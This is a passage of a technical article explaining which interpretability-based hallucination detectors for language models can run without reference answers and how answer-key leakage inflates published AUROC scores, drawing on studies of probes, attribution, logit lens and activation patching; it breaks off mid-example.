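# Interpretability metrics that depend on ground-truth answers unavailable at deployment

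## What a metric can and cannot know when a model is in use

Interpretability researchers study how an AI model gets from its input to its output, and they compute many metrics from a language model's internal workings. They often propose using these metrics to catch wrong answers. A high value should mean that an answer is probably false, or that the documents supplied with the question do not support it. Some of the metrics require the correct answer as an input. Researchers can compute these in a laboratory because test questions come with an answer key, but someone who asks a model a real question has no key and so cannot compute them.

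Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, asked Falcon-40B, an open language model now several generations old, which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297. The model answered "Robert the Bruce". TriviaQA, the dataset that supplied the question, gives William Wallace. Suppose that a member of the public had asked the same thing through an app. When the answer appears on the screen, the company running the model can record the following:

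- The prompt, which is the question plus any instructions the app adds.
- Retrieved text, if the app searches a document collection first and pastes passages into the prompt.
- The output, which the model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word.
- The logits. Before writing each token the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.
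- The activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the model's layers compute on the way to the logits. Each layer produces a list of them for each token.

The company does not have a reference answer (also called the gold answer), which is the answer a dataset records as correct. It also has no gold evidence, because no annotator has marked the passage that supports the correct answer. No one has labeled the model's output as correct or incorrect. The name "William Wallace" may well appear in a retrieved passage, or come second in the model's ranking of candidates, but nothing marks it as right.

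A metric is deployable if the company could compute it from the items in the list alone. An oracle-dependent metric needs the reference answer, the gold evidence or the correctness label for the item it scores. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) define error detection in the deployable sense, as predicting whether a response is correct from the prompt, the response and the model's internal states, without a search engine or second model.

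Access to a model's internals varies, but even full access does not supply a reference answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose users can inspect logits, attention and hidden states, with closed models, whose outside users see little beyond the final text. Reading activations on live traffic is practical for whoever runs the model. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that copies chosen activations out of a running model, token by token and layer by layer, and can stop a request when a monitor raises an alarm.

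### What the internals can be used for

Token entropy is a simple metric that can be computed at deployment because it requires only the model's next-token probabilities, not the correct answer. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token: H = −Σ p(t) log p(t), summed over the vocabulary. Pesaranghader and Li give the example "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". With probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy is about 0.90. If one word had a probability of 0.9, the entropy would fall to about 0.4.

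High entropy may be a sign of hallucination, which is output that is false or unsupported by its sources. Researchers define the term differently. Snyder and colleagues count any factually incorrect answer, while Orgad and colleagues include every type of error, including failures of common sense. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for a narrower class they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with the random seed. A detector is any procedure that scores each output by how likely it is to be a hallucination.

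Many detectors are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. Orgad and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies each of the activations h at one layer and one token by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned bias b, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct: P(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers hold, and developers later adapted them into monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) outlines.

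Attribution gives each part of the input, or each component inside the model, a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. Snyder and colleagues applied an attribution method called Integrated Gradients to the words of their questions. When Falcon-40B correctly answered which Mediterranean island has the resort town of Sliema, the scores were concentrated on "town" and "island". On the Scottish question, they were spread over the whole sentence. However, classifiers trained on these attributions did not make good detectors, performing close to random more than half the time.

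Every attribution has a target token, the output token whose logit or probability it explains. Snyder and colleagues explained the first token that the model itself wrote, which anyone running the model can see. Explaining the first token of "William Wallace" instead would generally have given different scores. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) write an attribution method as e(x, c), a function of the input x and the class c that the user asks about. The user can set c to the model's own prediction without the answer key, but not to the true class.

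Grounding, the degree to which an answer rests on the supplied sources, can mean two things. *ContextCite* (2024) calls an attribution contributive if it finds the sources that caused the model to write a statement, and corroborative if it finds sources that support the statement. A source can cause a statement without supporting it if the model misreads the source. For example, a passage might mention both Wallace and Bruce, and the model might pick the wrong man.

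Conversely, a model that learned a fact in training may give the same answer with or without the passage, so a passage that fully supports the answer may have little visible effect on it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore treats an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together. Researchers need gold evidence when they measure grounding by the share of attribution that falls on the passage annotators picked, but neither kind of grounding requires it by definition.

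### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Take four answers. The detector gives the two hallucinated ones 0.9 and 0.4, and the two correct ones 0.6 and 0.1. Each hallucinated answer forms a pair with each correct one:

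| Hallucinated answer | Correct answer | Hallucinated answer scored higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation uses only the order of the scores and needs no cut-off, but a company that wanted to warn its users would have to choose one. A cut-off of 0.5 would catch the hallucination at 0.9, miss the one at 0.4 and raise a false alarm at 0.6.

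Suppose that a step in the computation inadvertently uses the answer key and adds 0.3 to each hallucinated answer's score. The scores become 1.2 and 0.7 against 0.6 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer now scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC rises to 1, although the detector is no better at recognising hallucinations. Information about the label has leaked into the score meant to predict it. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage generally as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available.

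### Four uses of ground truth

Calculating the AUROC of 0.75 required labels showing which two answers were hallucinated. Every published AUROC likewise depends on ground truth, which includes reference answers, gold evidence and correctness labels. That alone does not make a detector unusable. Ground truth can be used to train a detector, tune it, grade it, or compute the score of the item being tested. A metric is oracle-dependent only if it needs ground truth to compute that score.

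A classifier trained on labeled past questions needs no label to score a new one. Snyder and colleagues, for example, trained their classifiers on a random 80% of each dataset and evaluated them on the other 20%. Farquhar and colleagues tested a baseline whose prompt contains up to 20 example questions with the true verdict on each. This method uses ground truth every time the model runs, but only for the example questions, so it is deployable. However, Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained with past labels on a model's hidden states did worse when the new questions came from a different dataset.

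Developers also need labels to tune settings such as the cut-off or the layer to read. The choice of layer can matter a good deal. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best layers for catching errors in mathematics were far from the best ones for history. Orgad and colleagues chose theirs using validation data, labelled items kept apart from the test items. Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on the test items would be leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) drew a taxonomy from errors in 17 fields, and it includes the equivalent mistake of selecting a model's input features with the test data included.

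After the detector has produced its scores, researchers label each answer, typically by having a program compare it with the reference answer, and then calculate the AUROC.

A practical test of the score is whether anyone could have computed it for the Scottish question before looking up who the guardian was. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar problem in a medical study that predicted hypertension from data that included patients' use of anti-hypertensive drugs. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and if the patient were already taking the drugs, there would be nothing left to predict. An oracle-dependent detector has both faults. It can't be run without the reference answer, and anyone who has that answer doesn't need the detector, because they can compare the answer with what the model wrote.

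Published accounts do not always distinguish the four uses. Pesaranghader and Li's table of detection methods has a column for whether each requires ground truth. Monitoring of internal states is marked "no", although a probe on those states needs labelled examples for training. A method that compares a model's reasoning with its answers is marked "yes", but the entry specifies training or evaluation. Someone choosing a detector for live use needs to know whether it requires ground truth at the moment of scoring, which a single column cannot show.

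### Why a metric that needs the answer can still be sound

Much interpretability research openly uses the correct answer, with good reason. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains one standard technique. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and looks at how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The measure Heimersheim and Nanda trust most is the logit of the correct answer, here "Rome", minus the logit of the incorrect one, "Paris". If, for example, this difference is 3 in the normal run and −1 after the overwriting, the component carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

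*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, also bases its measures on a logit difference between known correct answers. Using a known answer, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome, is not leakage in these experiments, because the researcher chose the prompt for its known answer and wants to find which components produce that answer. The conclusions hold only for the kinds of prompt tested.

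The same number becomes misleading when someone offers it as a detector. For example, the metric might be the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among all the other tokens. If the model gives one-token answers and always writes the token with the highest logit, then, ties aside, this difference is positive whenever the model is right and negative whenever it is wrong. Its sign restates the correctness label, so as a detector it reaches an AUROC of 1 on any dataset and with any such model.

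Readers can miss a metric's dependence on gold answers when a paper presents the score as a detector without listing those answers among its inputs. They can also miss it when the paper discloses the dependence only in an appendix. The best probe of Orgad and colleagues reads the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In a footnote to the main text, they say that an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow requests, finds these tokens. In an appendix, they explain that for open-ended questions they first searched the output for the gold answer and used the instruction-tuned model only when that search failed. They also describe how to do without the gold answer, but someone who read only the main text would think the whole procedure was deployable. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), by contrast, states explicitly that no feature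 reads a gold field and reports that corrupting that field left every feature unchanged.

### Five routes for the answer

Knowledge of the correct answer can reach a published detection result by five routes.

| Route | How the knowledge gets in |
|---|---|
| Target | The attribution explains the correct answer's token in place of the one the model wrote. |
| Position | The reference answer determines which token's activations the detector reads. |
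| Input text | The benchmark puts the reference answer into the text that the model processes. |
| Evidence | The metric counts attribution to the passage or image region that annotators marked as relevant. |
| Settings | Researchers choose the layer, cut-off or other options by their results on the test labels. |

The input-text route is a risk with teacher forcing, in which researchers feed the model a prewritten answer and read its activations. In live generation, the model writes its own answer and someone labels it afterwards. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) sorts hallucination benchmarks by which of these two methods they use.

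A metric that uses the answer key through the target, position or evidence route can't be computed without it, at least for some items. A detector that the answer key affects through its input text or settings may still run well on a new question. In that case the test is flawed, and the published AUROC can be higher than any its users will get.

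## Attributions computed for the correct answer

A researcher with a labelled dataset can choose the correct answer as the target of an attribution, but nobody can knowingly do so for a live question. Attribution scores computed this way contain information about the label. The effect is easiest to see in classifiers, which have a short list of classes, but it also occurs in language models, which have a vocabulary of tokens.

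### How an explanation can give away the label

Jethani and colleagues call an attribution method class-dependent if its scores for the same input can change with the class the user asks about. Most widely used methods are class-dependent. LIME and SHAP remove parts of the input and measure how the probability of the chosen class changes. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM calculate how sensitive that probability is to each part.

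Suppose class 0 and class 1 are equally likely. Feature A occurs three times as often in class 1 as in class 0, and feature B occurs twice as often in class 0 as in class 1. If the features occur independently within each class, these ratios multiply, so an input with both has odds of 3 to 2 in favour of class 1, a probability of 0.6. A model that uses both features predicts class 1 for every such input and is right 60% of the time.

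Suppose an attribution method picks the one feature that best supports a chosen class, and a reader who sees only that feature guesses the class. If the method explains the true class, it picks A when the true class is 1 and B when it is 0, so a reader who guesses 1 from A and 0 from B is always right. If the method explains the predicted class, it picks A every time, so the reader always guesses 1 and accuracy returns to 60%.

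| What the reader sees | Reader's accuracy | Average log-likelihood of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 60% | −0.67 |
| The feature that supports the true class | 100% | −0.33 |
| The feature that supports the predicted class | 60% | −0.73 |

The last column shows the average natural logarithm of the probability the reader gives the true class, so values nearer zero are better. A reader who sees only A gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, and one who sees only B gives class 0 a probability of 0.67. With the true class as the target, the average is 0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 0.67 = −0.33.

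Readers of the true-class explanation predict the correct answer more accurately than the model does, even though they see less of the input. The label determined which feature they were shown, and they recovered the label from that choice.

### The inclusion curve

Researchers need some way to grade attribution methods when no human has marked the important features. One standard test keeps only the highest-scoring n% of the features in each input and checks how well a model can still predict the label. Jethani and colleagues run this test with a separate model, called a surrogate, which they train on inputs with randomly chosen features masked so that it can make a prediction from any subset. Plotting its average log-likelihood against n gives an inclusion curve, and the area under the curve is the iAUC:

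iAUC = average over n and (x, y) of log p(y | the top n% of the features of x, ranked by e(x, y))

Here n runs evenly from 0 to 100, x is an input and y is its true label. Using the label as the outcome to predict is ordinary grading. The leak occurs in e(x, y), where the label also helps to select the features.

Training the surrogate on random masks prevents a different leak. A surrogate trained on the attribution method's own selections could learn to predict the label from which features are missing. Random masks contain no such pattern, so the surrogate has to base its predictions on the remaining features. The readers in the example also judged only the features they were shown, and the label still leaked to them.

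Jethani and colleagues prove that a subset of features can predict the label better than the full input does. Their Lemma 1 states that, for some class-dependent method, some distribution of data F and some n,

E[log F(y | top n% of x, ranked by e(x, y))] > E[log F(y | x)]

The proof uses an input with two numbers, x₁, which is random between 0 and 1, and x₂, which is always 0.5. The probability of class 1 is (x₁ + x₂)/2. The method sometimes raises the true class's probability and never lowers it. When x₁ is 0.2, for example, class 1 has a probability of 0.35. If the true class is 1, the method shows only x₂, which is constant and therefore uninformative, and the probability of class 1 rises to 0.5. If the true class is 0, the method shows x₁, and the probability of class 0 stays at 0.65.

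An explanation can therefore leak the label by hiding the evidence against it. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain". Given the whole note, a patient might have a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

Lemma 1 shows only that such cases exist. Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on three clinical tasks to find out whether common methods leak on real data. The tasks were detecting a heart conduction fault in electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and predicting from discharge summaries whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. When the methods explained the true label, the features selected by many of them predicted that label better than the full input did on all three tasks.

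A faulty surrogate could produce the same pattern if it had learned to predict better from few features than from many. To test this, Jethani and colleagues ran two methods that never use the label and so cannot leak it on average. Any gain over the full input in these runs had to come from errors in the surrogate. One method showed a slight gain on the photographs and the other on the discharge summaries, but these gains were smaller than those from the class-dependent methods, so leakage is more likely the main cause.

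### Explaining the predicted class

Replacing the true class with the predicted class ŷ removes the leak. The model computes ŷ from x, so e(x, ŷ) depends only on x. By Lemma 2, no method of this kind can satisfy the inequality in Lemma 1, whatever the data. The proof uses the data processing inequality from information theory, by which processing an input cannot add information about the label. In the worked example, the predicted-class explanation has an average log-likelihood of −0.73, below the −0.67 of the full input.

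The substitution can make the model's prediction look better supported than it is. A reader who sees only feature A gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, but the model, which uses both features, gives it 0.6. Lemma 3 shows that some methods do this for some inputs. Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician at the start of a shift who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model estimates the patient's risk of death at 52%. If the highlights explain only that prediction, the clinician will miss passages that point the other way and might have changed the patient's care. This is a serious weakness in a search for wrong answers, because the explanation of a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it.

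Jethani and colleagues propose methods that explain the whole distribution of probabilities over the classes. They call these distribution-aware. One of them, SHAP-KL, gives a set of features s the value

v(s) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | s))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities based on s are from those based on the full input. Each feature's score is its average contribution to this value over all the subsets that it could join. FastSHAP-KL trains a model to produce such scores in one step. An earlier method, REAL-X, also compares whole distributions.

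In the worked example, the divergence is 0.05 for A alone and 0.15 for B alone. If there is room for only one feature, A is still the better choice, and the reader will still be overconfident. The advantage of a distribution-aware method appears in longer explanations, where it favors including evidence on both sides.

The two approaches performed similarly when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. The table shows each approach's best iAUC on the three tasks. SHAP-S is a variant of SHAP that uses the surrogate.

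| Task | Best distribution-aware method | Best method explaining the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated Gradients, −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

The confidence intervals overlap for the electrocardiograms and the discharge summaries. REAL-X, the best method on the electrocardiograms, did worse on the photographs than six of the seven methods that explained the predicted class. In theory a distribution-aware method gives the highest possible iAUC, but none of the three optimises that measure directly. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over explanations of the true label, but state no general preference when the predicted label is explained.

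They also defend explaining one fixed class. For example, a chemist might want to know which parts of a molecule lead a model to predict that it will stop bacteria from growing. The chemist can ask about that outcome for every molecule, so the target carries no information about any one molecule's label.

### The correct token as a target

A language model's choice of the next token is a classification with one class per token in its vocabulary. Let y now stand for the correct token and ŷ for the token the model writes. A running vector h passes from layer to layer, and each component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block (MLP), adds its output to h. After the last layer, the model normalises h and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds a vector w(v) for each token v. The logit of v is therefore z(v) = w(v) · norm(h).

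Interpretability researchers use four scores that take the correct token as their target:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens rank | 1 + the number of tokens v for which w(v) · norm(h) > w(y) · norm(h), with h taken from an intermediate layer | The correct token's place if the model had to answer at that layer |
| Direct logit attribution | w(y) · o, where o is one component's output | How much the component adds to the correct token's logit |
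| Logit difference | z(y) − z(r), where r is a wrong answer | The correct token's lead over the wrong one |
| Activation patching | P(y) with the patch − P(y) without it | How far the correct token's probability changes when a researcher overwrites an activation |

The logit lens applies the model's last step to intermediate layers. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes a teaching tool for non-experts, warns that this is an approximation. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may drop in rank at later layers, and the model can use information that never appears among the top-ranked tokens.

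Recent work uses the lens both with and without the answer key. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracks the correct token's rank through a compressed version of the Mamba-2 language model. The rank levelled off between 3 and 5 on prompts about capital cities and reached 1 on "Two plus two equals four". *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) applies the lens to multiple-choice questions and calculates the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first at each layer, which requires the key. It also groups the options by the model's own final ranking and follows each group through the layers, which can be done for new questions without a key. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy at each layer for detection, and calculating this entropy requires no target token.

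Direct logit attribution works because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) explains that the logit therefore splits into one contribution per component, if the normalisation is treated as linear. A component that makes a large negative contribution to the correct token's logit pushes the model towards an error.

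The choice of score can change the result even when the target stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log probability hardly increases once the correct token is the most likely one. Rank changes only when one token overtakes another, so a component can contribute a good deal without affecting it. In experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching assigned more of the effect to the last token of a sentence's subject when scored by probability than by logit difference.

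### A logit difference that restates the label

García-Carrasco and colleagues compare the correct answer with its strongest rival:

m = z(y) − the highest z(v) among all other possible answers

They use m to find which parts of GPT-2 Small complete three-letter acronyms. Using m to detect wrong answers would be circular because, as explained earlier, its sign restates the correctness label if the model gives one-token answers and decodes greedily, always writing the token with the highest logit.

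A model's top two logits could be 13 and 11 on each of two questions, with the correct token ranked first on one, so that the model writes it, and second on the other.

| Model's answer | Logit of the correct token | Best other logit | Correct minus best other | Highest minus second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 11 | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong | 11 | 13 | −2 | +2 |

The last column gives the top-two margin, which anyone with access to the logits can compute. It is +2 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the two answers. When the model is right, m equals the top-two margin, but m is negative when the model is wrong, and knowing when to change the sign requires the answer key.

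The problem remains when m is split into parts. If a researcher subtracts each component's direct contribution to the best rival token from its direct contribution to the correct token, the differences add up to m, apart from any bias terms and the approximation in the normalisation. A classifier given these differences as separate features can learn to add them up. The correct token's rank at the final layer has the same problem, because it is 1 exactly when a greedy one-token answer is right.

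The match is looser in other settings. A model that samples its tokens at random will sometimes write one that does not have the highest logit. In a longer answer, the first token may agree with the reference while the rest does not, as when a model writes "William Shakespeare" for "William Wallace". If the researcher compares the correct token with one fixed rival, the sign shows only which of the two has the higher logit. In all these cases the score still depends on the answer key, so users could not reproduce its AUROC.

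### Tracing the correct answer to explain an error

The correct token is a reasonable attribution target when a researcher knows that an answer is wrong and wants to find out why. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that gets a fact wrong never retrieved the right answer, or retrieved it but output something else.

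The researchers gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries with a single correct answer, such as "The capital city of France is", to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model's most likely capitalised token did not begin the correct answer.

For each query, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of every feed-forward block at the last token of the subject and recorded the correct answer's best rank in any layer. On most of the queries that the models got right, this rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary. Yu and colleagues used this threshold to sort the errors. If the correct answer never reached the top 1%, they attributed the error to missing knowledge and called it an enrichment hallucination. If the answer did reach the top 1% but the model wrote something else, they called the error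 an extraction hallucination.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment hallucinations | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction hallucinations | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The lens shows only that information is present, so Yu and colleagues followed up with activation patching. They measured a model's preference for its wrong answer o′ over the correct answer o as log(P(o′)/P(o)). They added random noise to the subject of the query, kept the noise that made the model favour the correct answer, and swapped single activations between the original and noisy runs. Feed-forward blocks in the lower layers had the largest effect on enrichment hallucinations, and attention heads in the upper layers had the largest effect on extraction hallucinations, which agrees with the lens results. Both analyses rely on short factual prompts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is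 least accurate in early layers, where they locate the enrichment failures.

Yu and colleagues set out to explain errors they had already identified, so their use of the correct answer is not leakage. The correct token's ranks would detect errors poorly even if the correct answers were available. Flagging an answer whenever the correct token stayed outside the top 1% would catch only 22.1% of Llama-2's errors.

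The diagnosis can also guide a repair that needs reference answers only during training. Yu and colleagues trained models to retrieve more information about the correct answer in the feed-forward blocks and to favour it over the wrong one in the attention heads. For Llama-2, they used questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the model had got wrong, then tested it on rewordings of those questions. It answered 47.6% correctly, against 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of the answers that it had originally got right, against 82.3%. The test shows that the repair carries over to new wordings of the training questions, but not that it fixes facts absent from the training set.

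### Explaining the token that the model wrote

All four scores have a version that doesn't need the correct answer. A researcher can follow the rank of ŷ through the layers, split its logit among the components, or compare that logit with the runner-up's. Patching can use the probability of ŷ, or the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda consider KL divergence a good choice when the whole output matters, although it also measures changes that a researcher may not care about.

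Patching is also difficult in practice on live questions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a pair of prompts that differ in one key fact, but nobody has prepared a matching prompt for a question a user has just typed. One can instead overwrite activations with zeros, averages or values from a run with added noise, but these methods are less precise, and the results with noise depend heavily on the amount added.

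Snyder and colleagues built classifiers from Integrated Gradients attributions for the first token the model wrote. These classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.68 across six models and several sets of questions. Classifiers that used feed-forward activations from the same point reached 0.64 to 0.82, so the model's internal state did contain a usable signal. The attributions may have performed poorly because the first token was a line break in 96% of the responses. In those cases, they explained why the model started a new line, which may have little to do with the fact it was about to state. The choice of token is separate from the choice between explaining the correct answer and explaining the model's own.

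In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) obtained better results by following the written token through the layers. At each layer they recorded its rank, its probability, whether it was among the most likely tokens, and the entropy of the whole distribution. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these features and used the correct answers only to label the responses. The AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Classifiers that used the earlier layers did better than those that used the final layer alone.

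*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and adds them to the prompt. It defines a hallucination as content inconsistent with those documents, which it assumes are relevant and correct. It divides the probability of each token the model writes among seven sources. Four are the user's question, the retrieved documents, the earlier part of the response and the current token, which all act through attention. The other three are the feed-forward blocks, the model's initial representation of the current token and the final normalisation.

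The method runs the finished response through the model once and measures the written token's probability before and after each component. The change is that component's contribution. In a model with a single layer, for example, the probability might be 0.02 at the start, 0.30 after attention, 0.75 after the feed-forward block and 0.70 after the final normalisation. The contributions are then 0.02, 0.28, 0.45 and −0.05, which add up to the final probability of 0.70. The method then splits the attention share of 0.28 among the attention heads, giving more to heads that add more to the token's logit, and divides each head's portion according to where in the text the head attends.

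A large contribution from the feed-forward blocks is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore average the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech. They use the resulting 126 numbers per response to train a classifier on labelled responses. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses with hallucination labels, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 for Llama-2 7B to 0.91 for Mistral-7B. On Dolly, a smaller dataset, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The method beat its competitors in most of these comparisons, though another detector had a higher AUROC on two of the models. It took about 20 seconds per response on an A100 data-centre GPU, which is slow for a chatbot that has to warn users as they read.

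| Study | Information about the written token | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | Integrated Gradients scores of the question | 0.34–0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues | Logit lens features at every layer | 0.71–0.94 |
| Lu and colleagues | Contributions from seven sources | 0.71–0.91 |

These ranges show that attributions of the written token can support a useful detector without the answer key, and that how well the approach works depends a good deal on the details. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different models and datasets, and Lu and colleagues also defined hallucination differently.

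### What the substitution loses

Scores for the written token describe how the model arrived at its answer, and a model can arrive at right and wrong answers in much the same way. The simplest example is the earlier top-two margin of +2, which either a right or a wrong answer could have. Rank is even less informative about correctness, because a token chosen by greedy decoding always ranks first at the final layer. Only its rank in earlier layers can vary, and a wrong answer's rank may improve across layers as smoothly as a right one's.

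A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn which patterns tend to accompany errors, but the patterns may not transfer to another model. Lu and colleagues found that a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals was a sign of hallucination in Llama-2 7B but of an accurate response in the larger Llama-2 13B.

The substitution also rules out the kind of diagnosis that Yu and colleagues made, which requires checking whether the correct token reached the top 1% in some layer. They also compared the two types of error on four outward features, but only two can be measured without the correct answer. These are the strength of the association between the subject and the wrong answer, and the entropy of the prediction. The association was about twice as strong in extraction hallucinations as in enrichment hallucinations (1.69 against 0.81), so it might partly substitute for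 the diagnosis. Entropy was nearly the same for both types, at 4.76 for extraction and 4.54 for enrichment. Their text describes the model as less certain in enrichment hallucinations, but the slightly lower entropy indicates the reverse.

Liu and colleagues measured how much worse a score performs without the correct answer on a related task, telling good supporting documents from bad ones. They paired each question with a correct document, a version altered to support a wrong answer, and an irrelevant document. One score measured how much a document raised the log-probability of the correct answer. The other used only the model's internals. It was higher when the output closely matched the passages the model attended to, and lower the more the feed-forward blocks had changed the predictions.

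| Share of questions on which the correct document scored higher than | With the correct answer | With internals only |
|---|---|---|
| The altered document | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| The irrelevant document | 76.6% | 84.3% |

Averaged over four models, the internal score, which doesn't need the correct answer, did 5.6 percentage points worse than the score that does on altered documents, where the difficulty is knowing which answer is true. On irrelevant documents the internal score did better, perhaps because it directly measures whether the model used the document.

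In some tasks the prompt itself determines which answers are acceptable, so no substitute for the ground-truth answer is needed. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that operates websites by choosing from a list of available actions. They counted any action not on the list as a hallucination, and 32.6% of 2,071 actions were hallucinations. To find the components responsible, they disturbed the model's layers and attention heads one at a time and measured the change in the probability of a valid token. This resembles patching scored by the correct token, but the valid tokens come from the list in the prompt, so anyone running the agent could compute the score.

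Software can also catch these hallucinations by looking up the finished action in the list. An earlier warning is more useful. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, and it predicted hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. Its performance fell substantially when they changed the layout of the list.

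## Using the correct answer to decide which token to read

Probing a finished response requires choosing which token's activations to read. Most tokens in a long response reveal little about whether the answer is right. A researcher who has the reference answer can search the response for it and read the activations there, so the reference answer can affect the result even though it isn't part of the probe's input.

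### The gain from reading the answer itself

Orgad and colleagues tested this position on four open models: Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Their ten datasets include trivia, arithmetic, film casts, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The models gave free-form answers. Most datasets had 10,000 questions for training the logistic probes and 10,000 for testing them, but Math, the arithmetic set, had only about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing.

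They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models at the last of these tokens and at two positions that can be found without knowing the correct answer.

| Token that the probe reads | TriviaQA, Mistral | TriviaQA, Llama | Math, Mistral | Math, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
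| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA, reading the exact answer token instead of the last token of the response gives a gain of 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama. On Math, the gain is at least 0.12 in all four models. On the film-cast questions, however, the exact answer token does slightly worse than the last token in both base models.

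The choice of token also affects scores that need no training. When the lowest logit was used as a measure of confidence for Mistral on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.63 using all tokens in the response and 0.75 using only the exact answer tokens.

### How the published procedure finds the answer

A program can't apply the definition directly, because it would have to know which changes make an answer right or wrong. As mentioned earlier, the program relies partly on the reference answer instead. The appendix gives the full procedure:

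1. If a dataset allows only a few answers, such as "positive" and "negative", simple rules find the answer in the response.
2. If the question is open-ended, the program searches the response for the reference answer and marks it if it is there.
3. If that search fails, Mistral-7B-Instruct receives the question and the response and copies out the short answer, or outputs "NO ANSWER". The program checks that the copied text really occurs in the response, and allows up to five tries.
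4. The researchers drop every question for which this yields no valid answer.

The correctness labels come from nearly the same search. Orgad and colleagues generally count a response as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. So on open-ended questions, the program usually finds the answer in step 2 if the response is correct and in step 3 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Connecticut?" correctly once and wrongly once. A language model could plausibly produce the extraction in the right-hand column.

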